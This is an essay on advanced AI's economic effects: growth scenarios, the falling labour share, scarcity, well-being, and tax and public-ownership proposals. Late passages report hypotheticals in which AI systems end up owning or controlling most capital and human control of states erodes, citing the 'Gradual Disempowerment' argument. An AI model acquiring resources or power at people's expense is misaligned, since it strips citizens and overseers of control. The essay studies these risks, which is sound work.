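Transfers might even raise growth if weak demand were holding it back. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* finds that the economy would shrink only under extreme assumptions, but that job losses could reduce demand enough to keep growth near the low end of current forecasts. Giving displaced workers money to spend would then help put idle factories and offices to use.

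### If growth disappoints after the jobs have gone

Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if AI sharply reduces the labour share but growth stays ordinary. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which AI replaces people easily but does the work only somewhat better. They combine the productivity gains of their middle scenario with the job displacement of their extreme one, and assume that capital expands slowly. GDP in 2030 is 7.2 percent higher than it would be without AI, but labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the economy's gain.

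Slow growth in capital would also change the result that Tabarrok finds encouraging in the extreme scenario. If capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP would be 21 percent above its path without AI instead of 32 percent, and labour's share would be 41 percent. Workers as a group would then need a transfer of about 8 percent of GDP (0.60 ÷ 1.21 − 0.41) instead of none.

The need for redistribution may therefore be greatest when AI is only moderately productive. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where AI raises some workers' wages and lowers others'. The tax on the winners needed to keep anyone from losing starts at zero, rises as AI improves, and eventually falls because the winners gain faster than the losers lose. But if the aim is to keep a fixed ratio between the two groups' wages, the tax keeps rising. The choice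 between an absolute and a relative standard therefore affects how much redistribution is needed among workers, as well as between workers and owners.

The survey quoted by Marginal Revolution forecasts economic growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, with about ten million fewer jobs, even if AI progresses extremely rapidly. After ten years of growth at that rate, the break-even labour share is 52 percent. If labour's share had fallen to 40 percent, restoring workers' income would require redistributing 12 percent of GDP. At 10 percent growth, the same fall would require no redistribution.

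Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that productive technology makes the welfare state easier to run, and that countries already know how to support people who don't work. That is true if the extra output arrives. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz write in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that showing progress could make everyone better off is "too easy a goal", because somebody still has to explain how it will. A government that promises to restore workers' income in year two can't know whether it will have to make payments for nine years (at 10 percent growth) or 24 years (at 5 percent).

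## What would people still lack after several doublings?

The value of an income depends on what it can buy. If output grows at a rate *g* per year, it increases tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years until output is ten times as large |
|---|---|
| 2% | 116 |
| 5% | 47 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 100% | 3.3 |

Incomes in rich countries have risen this much before. The average American's income in 2000 was twelve times its level in the mid-nineteenth century, according to the economics site Econlib. Over those 150 years, Americans gained plentiful food, antibiotics and central heating, but in 2000 they still worried about rent, medical bills and who would look after their parents.

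### Food, homes and medicine for everyone

Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. He thinks an automated economy could reach this standard within a decade or so of full automation. His estimate excludes things people might start to want once production was cheap, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

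His figures for the United States roughly support that date. If Americans reinvested half of their output instead of about a fifth, a tenfold rise in consumption would require a 16-fold rise in output, or four doublings. Measuring the economy's size by electricity, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* gives 6.6 years for the first two doublings at that rate of reinvestment. If the other two took 20 months each, the total would be about ten years. In a solar economy that doubled every three and a half years, four doublings would take 14 years even without a slow start. Poorer countries make few of their own machines, so they might take longer or have to import machines. Ending material want within a decade or two of full automation is therefore physically plausible, if the output reaches the people who need it.

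That condition already matters for food. People can eat only so much, so as farms became more productive, the share of Americans working on them fell from 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent, as Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* Hunger today has more to do with poverty than with total output. DeLong (2017), in *Rethinking Productivity Growth*, put world output at about $30 per person per day, 20 times the level of the agrarian age, yet around 7 percent of people still lived on less than $1.50. Doubling that group's income would have cost at most 0.07 × $1.50, or about 10 cents per person worldwide per day. That is about a third of 1 percent of world output, so ending the worst poverty did not require explosive growth.

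Binder's estimate assumes no new technology, so his tenfold economy could have far more hospitals, scanners and existing drugs, but no treatments for diseases that are untreatable today. New treatments depend on research and trials, which extra factories speed up only a little.

### Why comfort could lag behind output

In the fastest build-out, most output is machinery, materials and energy. Consumption can't rise immediately, because several industries have no more output to spare for consumers. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* therefore allows a year to build new capacity before consumption grows.

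Goods could also become more expensive before they become cheap. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods in the short run. Idle factories would restart, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Electricians and welders would benefit, but a family waiting for a new home might not, because the crews and steel that could have built it would go to building robot factories. If the family's income came from an office job that AI had just taken over, it would face both higher prices and lower pay.

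How long this phase lasts depends on how much people choose to reinvest. Countries in an arms race might keep putting most of their output into factories and weapons for many years, so output could double several times with little change in their citizens' daily lives.

### What factories cannot multiply

Robots could build plenty of houses, but land within half an hour of central London would still be scarce. If everyone's income rose tenfold and the same people wanted the same 100,000 homes, rents would rise about tenfold and the same people would live there. Taller buildings would ease the shortage, but not for people who want a quiet street or an empty beach.

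Time is limited too. Suppose an adult is awake for 112 hours a week and spends 40 on paid work and 20 on chores. If machines took over both, free time would rise from 52 hours to 112. That would be a large improvement, but further growth couldn't repeat it because it can't add hours to the week.

The same limit applies to attention. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Every hour of one-to-one care that somebody receives is an hour that somebody else gives, so the average person can't receive more than the average person provides. Cost disease would make paid care expensive, but people with more free time could look after their own children and parents. People might also accept care from machines, which would remove the limit for them.

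Standing is the clearest case, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. In experiments by Imas and the economist Kristof Madarasz, bids for a product roughly doubled when bidders learned that a randomly chosen group would be unable to get it. The bidders were anonymous, so they weren't showing off, and they couldn't infer anything about the product's quality from a random exclusion. In a related experiment with art prints, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to that of an AI-made one.

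*The Industrial Explosion* goes further than Binder and suggests that everyone could have the material comfort that only the very wealthiest have now. Everyone may be able to have cars, clothes and medical scans like theirs, but not everyone can have the best view in the city or employ other people as the very wealthiest do. Who gets those things depends on distribution, however large the economy becomes.

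### New goods and new wants

People may also come to want things that don't exist yet. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting life after automation. This person might have expected people to have all the horses, yogurt and tents they could use, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

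Imas expects richer people to spend more on work in which the human is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. Rich American households already do. The top fifth by income spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Trammell objects in a comment on Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent more on such things since the Dark Ages. Incomes have risen hundreds of times over since then, yet performers still receive almost none of total spending. His objection is persuasive for performers, but less so for teaching and nursing, which employ many more people now.

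The two views have different implications for well-being. If people tire of machine-made goods, they will most feel the lack of human attention. If inventors keep producing goods that people badly want, such as drugs that slow ageing, the most painful shortage could be of the newest goods while they are still expensive.

### What GDP would leave out

Measured GDP growth from these gains depends on the prices used to value output. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care. Manufactured goods then become ten times as plentiful, while the amount of care stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, manufactured goods' share of spending falls to 9 percent.

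| Prices used to add up output | Rise in total output |
|---|---|
| Prices before the change | 5.5-fold |
| Prices after the change | 1.09-fold |
| Prices updated continuously | 1.8-fold |

Statisticians reduce the problem by updating prices every year, which gives a result close to the last row. But as Trammell explained in his Epoch AI interview, two economies that start out identical and end up identical could still record different growth under this method, because the same inventions arrived in a different order. The discrepancy disappears only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same proportion of income on each good when rich as when poor.

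Trammell also describes how a good's share of GDP rises and then falls. A new good starts with a tiny share because it is expensive and rare. Its share grows as it gets cheaper and people buy much more of it, then shrinks once they have nearly all they want. If every good goes through these stages, most spending is always on goods that are still fairly hard to make, and measured growth could stay moderate for a while even as daily life changed radically.

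More of the old goods can't always make up for the lack of a new one. Trammell points out that somebody who could consume only horses, in any number, might still be worse off than a middle-class American. The GDP of that horse economy would still double each time the herd did. GDP can also overstate gains in living standards during a build-out, because it includes the full cost of a new steel mill, which makes nobody more comfortable until its steel ends up in a home or a hospital. But DeLong argues that standard measures understate progress, because people can now choose from goods that earlier generations could not buy at any price.

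### How much is another doubling worth?

Economists often describe the value of consumption with a simple function. If *c* is a person's consumption, with today's level set to 1, then

well-being = ln *c* if η = 1, and (1 − *c*^(1−η)) ÷ (η − 1) otherwise.

η again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table covers the usual range of 1 to 2 and sets the value of the first doubling to 1.

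| Doubling of consumption | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4th | 1 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 10th | 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| All possible doublings together | no limit | 3.4 | 2 |

When η is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, although each takes twice as much extra consumption as the last. When η is 2, the first doubling provides half of all the well-being that growth could ever add. The function treats consumption as a single good, so it leaves out inventions that could make a late doubling add more well-being than an early one.

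The same function strengthens the case for sharing. Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit, and total consumption then rises from 10 units to 100. If they share it equally, each consumes 10. If one person receives the entire gain, that person consumes 91 and the other nine still consume 1 each. With η at 1, average well-being in the unequal case is the same as if everyone consumed 1.57. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, shared equally, would bring everyone to that level in 23 years. With η at 2, average well-being is the same as if everyone consumed only 1.11.

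So a tenfold rise that goes to one person in ten could be worth less than a modest rise that everybody shares. This comparison leaves out the possibility that large transfers could slow growth. If people mind being far behind their neighbours, as well as caring about their own consumption, the unequal outcome is even worse.

### Do richer countries and people report better lives?

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had become much richer without becoming clearly more satisfied with their lives. Most later studies have found that satisfaction does rise with national income. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) analysed surveys of 177,948 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. Countries with twice the GDP per person scored about 0.93 points higher on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, and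 0.61 points higher on a scale of everyday emotions. The pattern within countries over time was similar overall, but the link was absent or negative in several rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom.

Fors Connolly and colleagues do not claim that GDP caused the differences. They also cite a study co-written by Easterlin, which found no significant long-run link between growth and happiness in ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 and gave more weight to generous welfare states. People can also report high life satisfaction without a high income. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites, most with incomes below $1,000 a year, and found an average score of 6.8 out of 10.

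The European trend can't continue through many doublings, because the scale stops at 10. A country that averages 7 would reach the top after just over three doublings, about a tenfold rise in GDP. Well before then, either the gains would have to shrink or people would start to judge their lives by a higher standard.

The dispute about whether happiness levels off as income rises mostly concerns individuals. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth challenged this in 2021, using over a million reports that people made during the day. In his data, happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

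The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded that happiness levels off only for the least happy fifth of people. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this happens at $100,000, and that among the happiest people, happiness rises faster above that income. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the three had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence for any levelling off was weak, and there were few data above $200,000. A household whose income rose from $80,000 to $800,000 would be far outside the well-studied range.

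Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two much wealthier groups and found that happiness kept rising across this wider range. But Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* points out that the curve flattens when income is plotted in ordinary dollars. On Killingsworth's straight line, going from $500,000 to $1 million brings the same gain as going from $50,000 to $100,000, though it takes ten times as much money. Happiness can therefore keep rising with income even though an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's.

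Comparisons between individuals may also exaggerate the benefits of growth. Someone who earns more than other people has both more money and a higher rank, but growth that doubles everyone's income changes nobody's rank. In the European study, Fors Connolly and colleagues found that GDP no longer helped to explain life satisfaction once they accounted for how people felt about their household's income, though it still helped to explain everyday emotions. They describe this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that a tenfold rise in output would do less for people's satisfaction if rents rose so much that they still felt short of money.

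## Could governments collect the gains and share them?

If the share of income going to workers fell, governments would collect less tax from work just as displaced workers needed help. They would have to tax something else or own part of whatever earned the rest of the income.

### How much tax comes from work?

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024, as Price and Suresh (2026) report in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. Individual income taxes include tax on capital gains and dividends, which the Tax Policy Center estimates at about $271 billion for 2025, or roughly 5 percent of federal revenue (quoted in *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*).

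Most other rich countries rely more on value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption. The table gives the average tax mix from the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025).

| Source | Share of tax revenue, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| VAT | 20.5% |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
| Property and other taxes | 7.6% |

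Most personal income tax comes from wages. An OECD (2025) chapter on 29 countries puts the share from wages at 60 to 80 percent in 15 of them and higher in nine. If 70 percent is typical, taxes on work provide about 25.5 + 0.7 × 23.7 ≈ 42 percent of all tax revenue, or 14 percent of GDP.

When income moves from workers to owners of capital, governments still tax it, but they collect less. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that the US government would collect about 15 percent of AI income that went to owners of capital. The average federal tax rate for the richest fifth of households is 25.9 percent. The table applies 25.9 percent to all labour income and 15 percent to all other income.

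| Labour share | Revenue, share of GDP | Rise in GDP that would keep revenue the same |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.5% | none |
| 45% | 19.9% | 8% |
| 30% | 18.3% | 18% |
| 5% | 15.5% | 39% |

At 10 percent growth, the economy would make up even the largest of these losses in under four years. Rapid growth could therefore keep existing services running without new taxes, but during those years it would leave nothing extra for displaced workers.

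Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* argues that capital is not undertaxed, because companies pay tax on their profits and shareholders then pay again. The top rates support this. According to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), they are 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term gains. Together they take about 40 percent, slightly more than the 37 percent top income tax rate on wages. But few owners pay that much, because they can put off capital gains tax until they sell, their heirs can escape it, and companies can deduct much of the cost of new investment. Dynan and colleagues get their 15 percent by allowing for these reliefs and some evasion.

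Revenue also depends on who profits from AI. Price and Suresh find that if a few companies could charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages would become profits, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to raise as much from those profits as the government had collected from the wages. If competition pushed the price of AI down to its running cost, companies would have little profit to tax. Customers would get the gains as lower prices, and federal revenue could fall even if real output did not.

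The think tank ITIF (2026) advises against redesigning taxes around a falling labour share, because it expects most displaced workers to find new jobs. That is reasonable for modest automation, but even in a fairly mild scenario, the shift of income towards capital roughly halves the federal revenue that AI adds. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) describes a scenario in which GDP grows 3.3 percent a year and AI adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030. AI would add about twice as much if labour kept its share.

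### Taxing what people spend

Higher taxes on work can't solve the problem. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show that the most a government could raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is

labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share),

where ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of GDP when the labour share is 60 percent, but under 5 percent when the labour share is 5 percent.

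Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption instead, for as long as people do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share of a person's spending now or later. A 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. In their model of an economy without work, a government could keep raising the rate and dividing the revenue equally until everyone consumed nearly the same amount. In practice, evasion and the cost of collection would stop it much earlier.

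The consumption tax rate a government needs also depends on how much of their income people consume. US taxes at all levels come to about 25 percent of GDP, and Americans consume about two-thirds of their income, so a consumption tax that replaced every other tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent. If owners reinvested so much that consumption fell to half of income, the rate would have to be 50 percent, and if it fell to a quarter, the rate would have to be 100 percent.

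Under a consumption tax, owners who reinvest everything pay nothing until they spend. The delay need not cost the government anything in the long run, since the tax due grows with the wealth. But displaced workers need money sooner, so the government would have to borrow against taxes on spending that might happen decades later, in another country, or never.

### Taxing fortunes that grow at different speeds

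Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can replace workers, a global and highly progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

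The gap would then widen, because rich people save more and can get higher returns. For example, many of the fastest-growing companies sell shares only to large investors. The same proportional difference in returns matters much more when growth is fast than when it is slow. The table compares two fortunes that start out equal.

| Yearly growth of the two fortunes | Ratio after ten years | Yearly tax on the faster one that would keep them equal |
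|---|---|---|
| 6% and 4% | 1.2 | 1.9% |
| 30% and 20% | 2.2 | 7.7% |
| 60% and 40% | 3.8 | 12.5% |
| 120% and 80% | 7.4 | 18% |

A wealth tax that seems severe today could capture very little of the gains in an economy that doubled every year. A yearly tax of 2.5 percent of wealth takes half of a 5 percent return but only a fortieth of a 100 percent return.

Higher tax rates would slow growth if governments spent the revenue on consumption. In the one-good economy that doubles every 10 months when owners reinvest everything, a 30 percent tax on the net return would lengthen the doubling time to about 15 months. Governments could avoid most of that slowdown by reinvesting the revenue. Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. Their reason is that people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will consume themselves,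 so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than a tax on returns would.

One reply is that a consumption tax could equalise what people consume without penalising saving. Trammell and Patel concede this in a later addition to the essay, but object that the tax would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, with the same few people. The choice between a consumption tax and a capital tax therefore depends on whether the aim is to limit differences in living standards or in power. Albrecht questions whether a global capital tax is the only remedy. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that debates like this one often rest on unstated assumptions. An important one here is that property rights would survive an intelligence explosion.

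A comment on the essay goes further and predicts that AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, will end up owning most capital. Korinek and Lockwood analyse a similar case, in which AI systems control the capital and reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax would then collect almost nothing, and governments would have to tax the capital itself. In their simplest version, where η (how quickly extra consumption loses value) is 1, the best tax is about 4 percent of the AI's capital a year however fast it grows, because people value next year's consumption about 4 percent less than this year's. If η is 2, their formula becomes

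best yearly tax = 1 − √(0.96 ÷ *R*),

where *R* is how many times over the capital would multiply in a year without the tax. If it would grow 20 percent, the best tax is 11 percent. If it would double, the best tax is 31 percent, since people who will soon be far richer gain little by waiting. The calculation takes for granted that a government could still collect taxes from such systems.

### Taxing land, minerals and monopoly profits

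Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and its owners can't move it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits, data that nobody can reproduce, and monopoly profits. Governments could in principle take nearly all the income from such things without discouraging production. But this income is hard to tell apart from a normal return on investment. A mining company that finds a new deposit, for instance, needs some reward for looking.

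Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. The limit is much higher if urban land counts, but they expect it to fall back to about 5 percent if capital can move freely. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, restoring workers' income would take only 0.3 percent of GDP even if their share had fallen to 5 percent, so a resource tax could easily pay for it. At 10 percent annual growth, it would take 23 percent of GDP, more than four times the resource share. Resources might earn a larger share once robots and solar panels had covered much of the available land, but that could take a long time.

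Taxes on robots, computing or AI tokens can discourage investment when they fall on production. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax a robot that cleans someone's home, because that is consumption, but not one that works in a factory. They would tax robots and computing used in production mainly if AI systems came to control most resources.

### Owning part of the companies

Governments could also take shares in companies. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021), the head of OpenAI, proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of large American companies, payable in shares, and on the value of privately held land, payable in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part. Assuming that company and land values would roughly double in ten years, Altman calculated that each of 250 million adults would then get about $13,500 a year.

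Because the tax is a fixed percentage of market value, the payments rise with growth. American companies were worth about $50 trillion when Altman wrote. If their value doubled, the company part of the tax would pay each adult $10,000 (0.025 × $100 trillion ÷ 250 million). If their value instead grew 30 percent a year for ten years, it would pay each adult about $69,000. But the plan would do much less to limit inequality at that growth rate. After ten years of paying the tax in shares, existing owners would still hold 78 percent of their original stake, and those remaining shares would be worth almost 11 times what the full stake was worth at the start.

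The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on promises instead of taxes. AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits reached a substantial fraction of world output. If the threshold were 1 percent, a company would have to make about $1.2 trillion in profit a year, far more than any company ever has. Companies give up little by making this promise while such profits look unlikely. But it would raise no money if competition kept profits low or if the gains were spread over many medium-sized companies, and somebody would have to enforce it against one of the most powerful companies in the world.

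In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would start with shares donated by AI companies. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports industry estimates of a 1 to 5 percent stake, whereas a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require 50 percent. If the covered companies' profits equaled 20 percent of GDP, a 5 percent stake would bring in 1 percent of GDP and a 50 percent stake 10 percent.

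| Proposal | Growth or profits it assumes | Main weakness if growth is very fast |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's tax on companies and land | Values double in ten years | Owners' wealth grows far faster than the tax reduces it |
| Windfall Clause | One company earns a large fraction of world output | Depends on enforcing a promise |
| Public fund | None, but pays more if AI succeeds | A small stake stays small |
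| Trammell and Patel's capital tax | Full automation and very high returns | Capital moves to countries that don't tax it |

Dynan and colleagues see several advantages in public ownership over taxation. A narrow majority can cut a tax rate, but selling a public stake faces more political and legal obstacles. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxes so that their shareholders receive more, and under public ownership those shareholders would include the public. But a fund that bought only listed shares could miss much of the growth. Privately held companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel.

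A government could instead give shares directly to individuals. This spreads control more widely, but people could sell too soon. Shares sold for $1,000 would be worth about $110,000 ten years later if their value grew 60 percent a year. Dynan and colleagues suggest ways to limit this risk, such as giving people claims on a public fund but not letting them sell or borrow against those claims.

### What would a two-year delay cost?

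If output doubled every year, the economy would quadruple in the two years it might take to pass a law. Three-quarters of the capital would have been built in that time, and it would belong to whoever had reinvested. Taking a given share of the capital would cost no more relative to GDP than before, but the owners would have four times as much money to spend on resisting.

Tax systems have usually changed much more slowly. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares AI with the economic shifts that led to the welfare state, the modern income tax and VAT, and notes that governments sometimes responded late. More recently, according to Dynan and colleagues, much of the policy debate about American jobs lost to Chinese imports took place only after the damage had become entrenched.

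Even routine delays in collecting tax would shrink the government's share of fast-growing profits. A 30 percent tax on last year's profits takes 29 percent of this year's if profits grow 3 percent, but only 15 percent if they double. Governments would need to collect tax monthly or weekly to avoid losing much of their share.

Dynan and colleagues suggest starting a small public fund now and expanding it if necessary, or passing laws with automatic triggers. Such a law might, for example, require the government to start buying shares once capital's share of income passed a set level. Automatic triggers would avoid a second debate, but official statistics take months to compile, and share prices would probably rise before the government started buying because investors would expect the purchases. A small fund would cost little if AI produced less growth than expected, so acting early seems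 worthwhile even for someone who thinks explosive growth is unlikely.

### Would governments still have to answer to their citizens?

Binder argues that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep them accountable. Rulers who live on oil money can ignore their people, and often do. Binder warns that automation could "make every state a petrostate" if machines produced everything and fought the wars.

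*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument. One of its authors, in the comment on Trammell and Patel's essay mentioned above, lists what keeps people in control of states: human officials do the thinking, soldiers and police are human, citizens can revolt, and there are elections. The author expects all of these to weaken at about the time labour's share of income falls. Elections could continue, but a government that lost one could stay in power if machines enforced its orders.

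Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think redistribution should get easier for as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep political power because they could still cause destruction, even if they were no longer needed for production. The commenter objects that a biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that a government facing such threats would have a reason to control its population more tightly. This objection is convincing, so laws and institutions are the better hope.

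The opposite view is that sharing will become so cheap that it takes hardly any political will. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, or about 16 percent of GDP. After ten years of 30 percent growth, the same payment would take only 1.2 percent of GDP. Sharing might also be popular. In a survey they cite, 12,000 Americans imagined a future in which machines did almost all paid work, and only 6 percent wanted the government to provide no general assistance. More wanted guaranteed public jobs (39 percent) than a universal payment (31 percent).

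But low cost hasn't been enough in the past. In 2017, about a third of 1 percent of world output would have doubled the incomes of the poorest 7 percent of people, and richer countries did not pay it. Those people had no votes in the countries that could have helped them. The history of oil wealth suggests the same lesson. Norway and Alaska share their oil money widely, but both had democratic governments before they became rich from oil. Many oil states that didn't have shared much less. Low cost makes sharing easier for a government that already wants to share, but Binder describes the danger that it would stop wanting to.

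That strengthens the case for acting while governments still depend on workers. It is also a reason to prefer individual shares to a state fund, since a government that no longer answered to voters could keep the fund's income.

### Capital that moves abroad

A country that taxes capital heavily may drive it away. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. The investor can't easily move existing factories but can put all new investment in the low-tax country. If the investor reinvests all returns and nothing wears out, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country once the total has grown by half, which takes ln 1.5 ÷ ln(1 + return) years.

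| Yearly return | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years |
| 20% | 2.2 years |
| 100% | 7 months |

Short-lived equipment such as AI chips, which lose about 30 percent of their value a year, would speed this up. Automated factories could also go to places with few workers, or eventually to international waters and space.

Governments can put pressure on today's tax havens because the havens have small economies. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that didn't report American customers. An automated tax haven might not stay small. A country with 10 percent of world output that doubled every year, while the rest of the world grew 3 percent, would produce more than all other countries combined in just over three years. So an agreement would be easier to reach before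 any country had pulled far ahead. But Binder points out that a two-year lead means four times the production, which gives rivals a reason to refuse, since a tax that slowed their growth could weaken their security.

Taxes on consumption and land are much less exposed to this problem, because people care more about where they live than about where their factories are, and land can't move. A country acting alone could rely on those taxes and on shares in foreign companies, and wait to impose high capital taxes until other countries agreed to do the same.

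### Countries that own little of the AI industry

Poor countries have been able to grow faster than rich ones by importing machines and technology that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or end when machines no longer need workers. Each country's income would then depend mostly on how much capital its people owned at the start.

National taxes would do little for these countries. Altman's plan would pay only Americans, and a consumption tax in Kenya can't reach shareholders who live in California. Minerals would help some countries, but even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5 percent of world income. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's resources.

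A government could buy shares in AI companies before the boom. If a country with a GDP of $100 billion invested 1 percent of it and the shares grew 60 percent a year, they would be worth $110 billion after ten years, more than the country's GDP at the start. At 7 percent a year, they would be worth only $2 billion. But share prices may already reflect much of the expected growth, and a small fund might be unable to buy into the best private companies.

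Otherwise, poor countries would depend on the generosity of those that owned the machines, or on a commitment such as the Windfall Clause if its payments went to people everywhere. One percent of today's world output, shared equally, would be about $145 per person a year. That would raise the income of somebody living on $1.50 a day by more than a quarter. If world output grew tenfold, the same share would be worth ten times as much.
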